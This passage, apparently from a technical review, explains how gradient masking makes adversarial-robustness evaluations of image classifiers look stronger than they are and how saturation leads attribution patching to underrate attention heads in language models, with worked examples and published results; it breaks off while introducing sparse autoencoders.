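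The choice of stand-in also matters for spiking networks, whose units send a signal only when their input reaches a threshold. Engineers train these networks with a smooth stand-in, and attackers often reuse it. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can produce weak attacks that make a network seem more secure than it is, so it tries several stand-ins until an attack succeeds.

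#### Averaging

For random defences, Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws t_1, …, t_k before each step:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ_j ∇ₓ f(t_j(x)).

Averaging gradients over ten random draws per step was enough to attack activation pruning. The paper that introduced random resizing and padding had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible". That defence enlarges an image from 299 pixels across to some size below 331 and places it at random in a 331-by-331 frame, which gives 12,528 combinations. The attacker doesn't need to try them all, because a fresh sample at each step approximates the average. This method, expectation over transformation (EOT), reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

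Averaging gradients can also help against a deterministic defence whose loss is so jagged that neighbouring points have very different slopes. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) averaged the gradient over randomly chosen images near the current one. One network they attacked keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. On CIFAR-10, 100 steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 48.2%, and the same attack with averaged gradients reduced it to 30.7%.

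#### Changing the variable

Some preprocessors repeatedly adjust an image until it fits a set of "natural" images. Instead of differentiating through all these adjustments, the attacker can search among images that already fit. This requires a smooth function h with

g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z.

The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), follows the gradient of f(h(z)) with respect to z, and submits the resulting image, which g leaves unchanged.

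Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce, so the generator can serve as h. Athalye and colleagues found images from the generator that looked like the originals and fooled the classifier. A perfect search for the closest match would have left these images unchanged, but the defence's actual search is imperfect and altered them enough to stop the attack. The researchers then used BPDA instead, which succeeded on 45% of images. The 55% in the table is therefore due more to errors in the search than to the principle behind the defence.

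These methods still defeat newly tested defences. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. JPEG compression kept accuracy at 40.0% when the attacker did not know about it, but at only 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA. With added noise as the defence, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test used just 60 pages, but both drops are large. Privacy researchers have found the same problem in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training data. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), altered gradients may hide useful directions from one optimiser without removing them.

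### Attacks that work without gradients

An attacker can also estimate slopes by running the model on pairs of altered images. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) changes all pixels at once. It draws a list v of random +1s and −1s, one for each pixel, and computes

[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / (2η) × v,

where L is the loss and η the size of the change. One estimate takes two runs of the model, however many pixels there are, but it is very noisy, so the attacker averages many.

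SPSA works without a differentiable model, but only if η is large enough. In the rounding example, changing 0.45 by 0.01 in either direction still gives 0.5 after rounding, so the estimated slope of the score is zero. With a change of 0.1, the two rounded values are 0.5 and 0.25, the scores are 0.1 and 0.35, and the estimated slope is −1.25, which has the correct sign.

Square Attack changes square blocks of pixels at random positions and keeps a change only if it brings the model closer to a wrong answer, so it doesn't need to estimate slopes. It can jump across a flat region because it usually changes pixels by the maximum allowed amount. It is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, the test suite that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. Two others are versions of their self-adjusting PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using the loss based on differences between logits. The fourth,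 FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the answer. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), testing new defences with AutoAttack has become an "unwritten rule".

A model that survives a gradient-free attack is not necessarily safe. Eustratiadis and colleagues also tried ZOO, another attack that estimates slopes from the model's outputs, against the network that keeps only its largest activations. Accuracy under ZOO was 70.2%, far higher than under PGD, even though the network's gradients were partly masked. Designers can also build defences specifically against gradient-free attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes one that alters the scores an attacker sees so that they consistently point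 in a wrong direction. Averaging the scores doesn't help the attacker, because the error is the same each time.

### Adversarial training and its shortcuts

Adversarial training needs no preprocessor. It sets the weights θ by solving

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ∈Δ} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where Δ contains all permitted changes δ to an image. The inner part looks for the change that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that loss, averaged over the training images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so an attack has to stand in for the maximum.

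PGD training uses a multi-step attack to generate its training images. In their 2018 review, Athalye and colleagues could not push its accuracy below what its designers had reported. The model's gradients were still useful for attacks, which fooled it on about half of the images. Gradient masking is probably hard to learn in this setting, because the gradients would have to steer PGD off course over many steps and from different random starting points. However, the resulting robustness is limited mainly to the kind of image change used in training.

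Cascade training also withstood the attacks, but its designers had claimed much less robustness for it. It trains a model on multi-step attack images made from another model, together with single-step images, which take less compute to make. At a perturbation limit of 0.015, its accuracy was 15%, compared with over 70% for PGD training.

#### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) replaces the inner maximum with a single large step. This takes far less computation, but partway through training the model may suddenly lose its resistance to every attack except FGSM. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 this way. In one pass through the data, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, but it still resisted FGSM. In a rerun with more frequent measurements, accuracy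 on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80% during the collapse. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so that test would have been misleading.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) tested a collapsed model with FGSM steps of different sizes. Its accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255, close to the 8/255 used in training. The network had learned to answer correctly near where the training attack lands, but not at points between there and the original image. Its loss had become so curved that one large step passed over the images that would have fooled it.

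The evidence fits curvature better than Pan's explanation, in which saturated logits create a flat region where short attacks stall. Ten steps of PGD fooled the collapsed model on nearly every image, so the gradients cannot have been zero. Agreement between the single-step and PGD directions also fell from 0.82 to 0.00, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This suggests that the single-step gradient pointed the wrong way.

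The flat region here is in the training loss as a function of the weights. Pan compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier in training, which had remained robust. Along the straight line between them, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77%. The gradient of that loss therefore barely pushes the weights back toward the robust ones.

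Pan restores the averaged weights whenever accuracy under PGD drops. This prevented collapse in every run when combined with a training method that also keeps the outputs for clean and attacked images close together. It does not work for plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights drift too. Teymourian and colleagues instead vary the step size and monitor whether the gradients before and after the step agree. In one run, this agreement began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies diverged. Starting from a trained model may also help. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), single-step training from scratch collapsed at a limit of 8/255, but fine-tuning only a small part of a pretrained network remained stable up to at least that limit.

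#### Masking in TRADES

Multi-step training can produce masked gradients too. TRADES, a popular method, minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β × max_{δ∈Δ} KL(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term is the cross-entropy on the clean image. The second, weighted by β, measures how much an attack can change the predicted probabilities. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained models with TRADES on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset, changing only the random seed. With β = 3 and their other default settings, 7 of 10 runs showed signs of masking, meaning that accuracy was at least 8 percentage points higher under PGD than under Square Attack.

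The table gives the accuracy of two runs with identical settings.

| Attack | Normal run | Masked run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD, ten steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy | 23.9% | 19.2% |
| Square Attack | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack, all four parts | 20.3% | 10.4% |

Anyone choosing between the two runs by PGD would pick the masked one, which is only about half as robust. Masking depends heavily on the settings. All ten runs with β = 1 were masked, and none with β = 6 were. Masking was much rarer on CIFAR-10, appearing in one of six runs with β = 1 and in none with β = 3.

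Li and colleagues detect the problem during training with FOSC, a quantity that uses the gradient to estimate how much further the loss could rise if the attack continued. A large value means that PGD has not finished searching. When the value is too high, they add noise to the next ten batches of images, which moves the model out of the masked state. In their tests, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.9% to 20.0%. FOSC works for the jagged losses they observed, but it would miss the saturation found in the ballot readers, because when the gradient is exactly zero, FOSC is also zero and the stalled attack appears to have finished.

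### Warning signs and stronger tests

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of masked gradients:

1. Single-step attacks work better than multi-step attacks.
2. Black-box attacks, which do not use the defended model's gradients, work better than white-box attacks.
3. Attacks fail on some images even with no limit on the change.
4. Random sampling finds harmful images where gradient-based attacks find none.
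5. Raising the limit does not make attacks more successful.

In each case, an attacker with more information, more steps or more freedom does worse than expected, so something must be wrong with the attack. The ballot readers showed the third and fifth signs, and the masked TRADES runs showed the second.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof of real robustness. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise inside a network, and its designers had reported that it showed none of the signs. Popovic and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained network and attacked the network with a limit of 4/255. The noise raised accuracy under ten steps of PGD from 50.9%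 to 60.6%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the network was less robust with the noise than without it.

The checklist misses such cases because noise makes gradients worse but not useless. Multi-step attacks can still beat single-step ones, and a large enough perturbation limit can still reduce accuracy to zero. Even so, *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same five checks to rule out masking in a new defence.

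A more demanding test plants harmful images and checks whether the attack finds them. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this as follows:

1. Make many random variants of a clean image, some well within the attack's limit and others exactly at it.
2. Keep the defended network but remove its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the inner variants, including the original, from those at the limit. Skip the image if the separation is not perfect.
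4. Run the original attack on the modified network.

Every image variant at the limit now counts as a success, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support any claim of robustness. Random sampling with a similar number of tries shows how difficult the test is. For 11 of 13 published defences, the original attack failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. An attack that finds the planted images may still miss others.

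To check whether the gradient helped their attack on Hyperprior, Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient through the compressor with random numbers and ran 400 steps of PGD at a limit of 8/255. Accuracy was 79.2% with the true gradient and 78.7% with noise, compared with 79.2% without an attack. The true gradient was therefore no more useful than noise. Attacks with stand-ins were much more successful, which confirms that the true gradient was hiding a real weakness.

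For compressors that fill in realistic detail, however, they concluded that realism provides genuine robustness. For one of these, CRDR, the true gradient worked better than either stand-in at 4/255, and the high-realism version resisted attacks better than the low-realism version. This comparison supports some benefit, but its size is uncertain. At 4/255, the high-realism version's accuracy was 36.1% after ten steps of PGD and 19.2% after 400. They did not report the noise test for CRDR.

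Another diagnostic compares the gradient with slopes measured by changing the input. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, applied it to their own defence, which places several small filters in front of a classifier and trains them to have conflicting gradients. They chose random directions v of length 1 and compared v · ∇L with

[L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / (2η).

The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on η, and they took this as evidence against masking. But an image of the usual size for this classifier has 150,528 values, and the median gradient length was 1.67, so the slope in a random direction would typically be only about 0.003. The differences were therefore larger than the typical slope, and the test gives little assurance that the gradient points in the right direction.

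## Attention heads that attribution patching ranks too low

Saturation can also mislead researchers who use gradients with respect to a language model's activations to study how the model reaches an answer. It particularly affects attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another. Attribution patching, a popular gradient-based method for finding the heads that contribute to an answer, gives parts of some heads scores near zero even though the answer depends on them.

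### Activation patching and its shortcut

Activation patching measures how much one component of a model contributes to an answer. It requires two prompts that differ in some relevant way. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, used one prompt that names the city of Barcelona and leaves the model to fill in the country, and another that names Beijing. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
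2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the one saved from the Beijing prompt.
3. Let the later layers recompute, and record how much the log-probability of "Spain" changes.

Let a be the component's activation on the first prompt, a + δ its activation on the second, and M the quantity of interest, here the log-probability. The effect of the patch is

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a).

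Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. On a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, counting each neuron once per token position, so patching them all would take 2.7 billion runs.

Attribution patching estimates the effect from the gradient instead:

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ.

Two forward passes give the activations, and one backward pass gives the slopes for every component. Researchers can then check the largest estimates by patching those components. This check removes false positives, but it misses important components whose estimates are close to zero. Kramár and colleagues therefore focused on false negatives.

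### A saturated attention weight

At every token position, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query at the current position with the key at position j, number by number, and adds up the products to get an attention score s_j. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights w_j, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values v_j:

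output = Σ_j w_j v_j.

If a patch changes only one key, the other scores stay the same, and the attention weight on the patched position is a sigmoid of its score s. With two positions and a score of 0 for the other one, this weight is σ(s).

Suppose the score is 10 on the first prompt and −2 on the second. The patch lowers the weight from 0.99995 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope of the sigmoid at 10 is 0.0000454, so attribution patching predicts a change of 0.0000454 × (−12), or about −0.0005, which is too small by a factor of about 1,600.

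A natural improvement is to include the curvature:

Δ ≈ σ′(10) × (−12) + ½ σ″(10) × (−12)².

Since σ″ = σ′ × (1 − 2σ), the second derivative at 10 is about −0.0000454, and the second-order term is −0.0033. The total is about −0.004, still 230 times too small. Adding higher-order terms would not help either, because the series converges only for moves shorter than about 10.5, and the patch moves the score by 12.

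It does help to divide the patch into smaller moves and recompute the slope and curvature at the start of each. The table shows this for five moves of −2.4.

| Score at start of move | Estimated change in weight | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | −0.0002 | −0.0005 |
| 7.6 | −0.0026 | −0.0050 |
| 5.2 | −0.0286 | −0.0518 |
| 2.8 | −0.2675 | −0.3440 |
| 0.4 | −0.7132 | −0.4795 |
| Total | −1.01 | −0.88 |

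The total is 15% too large and would make the weight negative, which is impossible. Still, nobody would overlook a component with an estimate of −1.01. The improvement comes almost entirely from the last two moves, which start where the sigmoid is steep.

Attention weights close to zero cause the same problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α), which is 9.2 for a weight of 0.0001. Trained interventions can produce such a change even where ordinary patching does not, and so exaggerate a component's effect.

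### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Saturation was already a familiar problem for methods that attribute a model's answer to words or pixels. Gradient-times-input, an early method, multiplies each input value by the slope of the output with respect to that value. This is the same calculation as attribution patching with an all-zero second input, apart from the sign.

Hao tested gradient-times-input and integrated gradients on a hand-built network that detects certain letters in a certain order, such as an a with a b somewhere after it. One setting controls how saturated the network is. When Hao raised it to 8, gradient-times-input gave every letter of "accb" a score of zero, although the network still classified the string correctly because of its a and b. Integrated gradients still produced nonzero scores at a setting of 64, but its scores at 8, 16 and 64 differed even though the three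 networks were almost identical.

Integrated gradients scores feature i of an input x, relative to a reference input x′, as

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt.

When the average of ten evenly spaced slopes replaces the integral, the method estimates the change in the attention weight as −0.886, close to the true −0.881. This takes ten backward passes. The five-move calculation also takes ten, two per move, but it gave −1.01.

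DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs no intermediate points between the reference and the actual input. It compares each unit's output on the two inputs and replaces the slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. For the attention weight, this ratio is −0.88 / −12 = 0.073, and multiplying it by the change in the score gives the exact change in the weight. A deep network requires combining the ratios across layers, so DeepLIFT's attributions may not match the effect of changing one input alone.

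Integrated gradients has its own weakness, which Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found in image classifiers in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They followed the line from a blank image to a photograph and recorded the logit of the correct class. In one classifier, Inception-v3, the logit covered 90% of its total change in the first 28% of the line, on average. The rest of the line accounted for only a tenth of the change, but its contributions to the pixel scores were about 2.5 times as large as those of the first stretch. These contributions were positive for some pixels and negative for others, and mostly cancelled when added up, so the logit was nearly flat along the line even though it still changed in other directions.

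These contributions were mostly noise. Miglani and colleagues ranked the pixels by score and compared the effects of removing the highest-ranked pixels first and removing the lowest-ranked first. A good ranking produces a large gap between the two. The gap was 0.28 for scores from the first stretch alone, 0.25 for the whole line and 0.16 for the saturated stretch. They recommend plotting the output along the line before trusting the scores. They also repeat DeepLIFT's advice to explain the logit instead of the softmax probability, which can saturate further.

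Averaging slopes also helps to find circuits, the small sets of connections inside a model that produce a behaviour. *EAP-GP* (2025) compares attribution patching of connections, a version that uses integrated gradients, and a new method designed to avoid saturation. On a task about countries and capitals, with circuits limited to 0.8% of the connections, the three methods scored 44%, 75% and 83% respectively. But on a grammar task with a limit of 2%, the integrated gradients version scored slightly higher than the new method, at 98.7% against 98.3%.

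### Recomputing the softmax

Kramár and colleagues patched the components of Pythia-12B, an open language model, and compared each component's true rank with its rank under attribution patching. Attribution patching ranked many queries and keys with large effects far too low. In many of these cases, replacing the query or key substantially changed an attention weight, as we would expect from saturation.

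Their remedy is to calculate the step that causes the problem exactly. For each patched query or key, they recompute the attention weights and then use the gradient only for the rest of the network:

Δ̂ = Σ_k (w′_k − w_k) × ∂M/∂w_k,

where w′_k is the weight after the patch. In the sigmoid example, the calculation would start from the true change of −0.88. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes. On the city prompts, it removed most of the false negatives among attention components.

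A second group of false negatives comes from cancellation rather than flat regions. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, so the true total is 0.1. If the gradient gives −1.0 for the indirect effect, the estimated total is zero.

GradDrop counteracts such cancellations. It blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, computes an estimate each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. When it blocks the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate becomes 1.0, so the average cannot be zero. GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, or about half that with some reuse.

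The evidence for this explanation is reasonable but incomplete. Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons that GradDrop had helped most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, which indicates strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects. Cancellation depends on the prompts, so GradDrop helps less when researchers average over many prompt pairs.

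The full method, called AtP*, combines the softmax fix with GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend it for single pairs of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they suggest the softmax fix alone for attention components and ordinary attribution patching for neurons.

Neither fix guarantees that nothing is missing, so they added a test that does not rely on gradients:

1. Set aside the components with the largest estimates, for example the top 1,024.
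2. Patch random subsets of the remaining components, many at a time, and record the effect of each subset.
3. For each component, compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average for those that don't.
4. Use a statistical test to find an upper limit, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any component outside the top group.

When the test finds nothing, it puts an upper limit, at a confidence level such as 99%, on the effect of any remaining component. It assumes that the components' effects roughly add up, and interactions between them can bias the result.

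One kind of interaction occurs between attention scores. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores alone shifts all the weight to the other position, which holds the same value, so the output remains 1. Removing both shifts the weight to the third position and changes the output to 0.

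The gradient with respect to a score is

∂M/∂s_j = w_j Σ_k w_k (g_j − g_k),

where g_k is the slope of M with respect to weight k. It vanishes here because the two positions that matter have equal slopes, even though a weight of 0.5 is as far from saturation as possible. Recomputing the softmax doesn't help. Removing the first score changes the weights by −0.5 and +0.5, and with equal slopes these changes cancel. Activation patching also gives zero, and this is the correct answer to the question of what one score does alone. It is misleading only for someone who concludes that neither position matters.

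Edin and colleagues compute the gradient with a higher softmax temperature. This spreads the weights over more positions, including some with different values, so the slopes no longer cancel. Their method is meant to estimate the effect of changing several scores together, so it can do well in circuit searches but still estimate the effect of a single component poorly.

### Correcting estimates with curvature

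Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, apply the curvature correction from the sigmoid example to whole networks. An activation is usually a list of many numbers, so its curvature is a table, called the Hessian and written H, with an entry for every pair of numbers. The effect of a patch is then

Δ = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

The table would be very large, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. Software can compute it with two backward passes. The first computes the gradient, and the second differentiates the single number ∇M · δ.

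The same terms provide a warning signal, the reliability score:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|.

A small R means curvature would barely change the estimate. Zhang and Wang tested a cut-off of 0.3 for R on 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a smaller relative of Pythia-12B. The cut-off flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that inaccurate.

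The correction reduced the median error for attention heads from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M, from 5.1% to 1.3% in GPT-2 Small, from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma-2-2B. The results for the most important heads were less consistent. The next table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the "names" task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In the "facts" task, it completes factual statements.

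| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
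| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction step more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches that were too large for the approximation. Dividing the patches into five steps brought the error below its original level.

The errors on factual prompts are harder to explain. Integrated gradients, applied to one head at a time, should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, and so should the multi-step correction. On Gemma-2-2B, the two methods agree almost perfectly, but both are about 40% away from the measured effects. On the names task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35, although more steps should not increase the error. Some of the remaining error therefore probably comes from how the experiments measured or computed the effects, not from curvature.

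Attribution patching underestimated a head in the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small that detects repeated words. This head matters in the names task because the repeated name is the wrong answer. Its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest of 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so it was flagged by the cut-off. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, which recovered only about two-fifths of the missing effect but was enough to include the head in a circuit of 20 heads.

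### Local saturation or the rest of the network?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the network's later layers, and that local fixes such as AtP* are "structurally incomplete". They support this by comparing the curvature of the whole network with that of the patched neuron's own activation function. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on local curvature produced errors above 750%.

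This comparison does not test AtP*, because AtP* does not use local curvature. Its softmax fix calculates the actual change in the attention weights, however far the patch moves the score. In the sigmoid example, a correction based on curvature gives −0.004 and recomputing the function gives −0.88, so the failure of the curvature correction is not evidence against recomputing.

The experiments also could not have revealed the problem that the softmax fix addresses. Zhang and Wang patched the outputs of attention heads, which come after the softmax, whereas Kramár and colleagues found the false negatives among queries and keys, which come before it. Zhang and Wang included a method labelled AtP* in one comparison. It reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while their own correction reduced it to 1.0%. But they wrote this version of AtP* themselves, and they describe it as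 using a linear approximation for the softmax, which the original avoids. Their description of GradDrop also differs from the original.

Their own results on neurons suggest that local effects can be large. Researchers can patch a neuron either before or after its activation function. The intervention is the same, since later layers receive the same number in both cases, and only the gradient estimate differs. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the activation function and 6.2% after it. Most of the error in the first case must therefore come from the neuron's own function. One correction step reduced it to 15.6%, which is worse than patching after the function with no correction at all. Kramár and colleagues had patched neurons after the function for this very reason. (A neuron that is switched off poses a further problem, because the slope of its function may be zero.)

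The correlation between local and network curvature may be weak because Zhang and Wang compare the network's curvature with f″(z) alone. By the chain rule, a neuron's activation function f contributes f″(z) times the slope of M with respect to the neuron's output to the network's curvature. Without the slope, the comparison is a poor measure of how much of the curvature is local.

However, AtP* does leave some errors uncorrected, because it recomputes the softmax but relies on ordinary gradients for all later layers. It would not have helped with the GPT-2 head that detects repeated words, because that error arose after the head's output. A combined method could recompute the softmax exactly and then correct for curvature in the later layers.

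For a saturated query or key, the curvature method is better at detecting an unreliable estimate than at correcting it. In the sigmoid example, the first term is −0.00054 and the second is −0.0033, so the reliability score is 6, twenty times the cut-off. The method would flag the component, but after one correction step the estimate would be only −0.004, and the component would still rank low.

The flag also doesn't mean that the component matters. Far out on the sigmoid, the curvature is almost equal in size to the slope, so R is close to |δ|/2 and depends only on how far the patch moves the score. A patch that raises the score from 10 to 22 also has an R of about 6, but changes the weight by only 0.00005. A researcher has to run the patch, or at least recompute the softmax, to tell the two cases apart.

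If the weight rounds to exactly 1, as the ballot readers' probabilities did, the slope and the curvature can both be exactly zero. The reliability score is then zero divided by zero. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite whenever the first-order estimate is zero, so the component is still flagged, but the correction adds nothing. The same rule also flags every component that truly has no effect.

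A simpler change is to take the gradient halfway between the two activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that this gave more accurate estimates than taking it at the starting point, as attribution patching does. In the sigmoid example, the halfway point is a score of 4, where the slope is 0.0177, which gives an estimate of −0.21. This is still too small by a factor of four, but large enough to notice.

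### When exact patching is cheaper

Zhang and Wang present their correction as an alternative to integrated gradients that takes less compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so ten steps of integrated gradients for each head take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. Their one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours. With equal numbers of backward passes, the five-step correction and integrated gradients were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks in smaller models, and the correction did better on the other two.

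But researchers can directly measure the patching effects that both methods estimate. Exact patching of all 1,024 heads takes 1,024 forward passes per prompt, less than a tenth of the computation that integrated gradients requires. Calculating a separate correction for each head also takes more computation than patching the head.

A curvature correction can save time only if many components share the same backward passes. Zhang and Wang describe reading the corrections for all components from a single product Hδ. The entry for component i in such a product is

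δ_i Σ_j H_ij δ_j,

which includes interactions with all the other components. Patching component i alone involves only the term with j = i. The interactions can be much larger than this term, as Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found in a follow-up study. Across all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B, the combined size of a head's interactions was typically 77 times that of its own curvature.

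The follow-up also timed the methods. The next table shows their errors and times for neurons in Gemma-2-9B on the names task. The error is the sum of all errors as a percentage of the sum of all true effects, and the time is for one layer of 14,336 neurons. The curvature corrections and integrated gradients covered only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

| Method | Error (%) | Seconds |
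|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47 | 0.3 |
| Exact patching of the largest estimates | 1.29 | 2.6 |
| One-step curvature correction | 1.32 | 18.7 |
| Five-step curvature correction | 1.31 | 169 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31 | 147 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| Exact patching of all neurons | 0 | 125 |

Applying the five-step correction to 256 neurons took longer than exactly patching all 14,336. In a separate measurement, one Hessian-vector product required about as much computation as 15 exact patches. Zhang and colleagues also ranked neurons with AtP*, then exactly patched those with the largest estimates. The error fell only from 1.292% to 1.286%, which is unsurprising because the softmax fix in AtP* applies to queries and keys rather than neurons.

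Guided-AP, a new method, runs exact patching on 256 neurons. It draws 64 of them from across the whole range of estimates, measures attribution patching's error on each, and adds the median error to the estimates of all neurons that it does not patch. The other 192 are the neurons with the largest estimates. Across three tasks in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with patching only the neurons with the largest estimates for the same amount of time.

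The first version of Guided-AP adds the same amount to the estimates of all unpatched neurons, which works because many neurons share a small error in the same direction. It would not help find a single component with a large effect and an estimate near zero. The addition leaves the order of the unpatched neurons unchanged, so that component would stay near the bottom unless it was among the 64 patched neurons. A second version learns each attention head's usual error from earlier prompts, but it chooses which heads to measure by the size of their estimates. On factual prompts, it measured only 13% to 18% of the heads and left the rest uncorrected. The random subsets that Kramár and colleagues use are better suited to finding such a component, because they include it as often as any other component outside the top group, whatever its gradient.

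## Switched-off units: dead dictionary features, unselected experts and untrained tokens

A saturated attention weight usually keeps a tiny slope, which researchers can work around. A dead ReLU unit has a slope of exactly zero on every training input, so gradient descent can't switch it back on. Dead units are a particular problem for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find concepts in a language model's activations.

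### A dead unit worked out by hand

Take a network with a single unit, ŷ = v × ReLU(wx + b), and train it to reproduce its input x, which can be 1, 2 or 3. Let w = −1, b = 0.5 and v = 1. The values that enter the ReLU, called pre-activations, are −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5, so the output is always 0. For the squared error L = (x − ŷ)², the slopes are

∂L/∂w = −2(x − ŷ) × v × ReLU′(wx + b) × x,

∂L/∂b = −2(x − ŷ) × v × ReLU′(wx + b),

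∂L/∂v = −2(x − ŷ) × ReLU(wx + b).

The first two contain the slope of the ReLU, which is 0, and the third contains its output, which is also 0. No weight moves, although the average error is 4.67 and w = 1, b = 0 would reduce it to zero. Raising w from −1 to −0.6 does not change the error. The error starts to fall only when w passes −1/2, where the unit switches on for x = 1, and at w = 0 it is 2.92. Adam can enlarge a tiny gradient, but it does not help here because the gradients are exactly zero.

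### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons in language models are often hard to interpret. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so each concept is a direction in the activations that involves many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into feature activations,

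f_i = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i),

and its decoder uses them to rebuild x:

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i.

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and the full set of directions is called a dictionary. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i,

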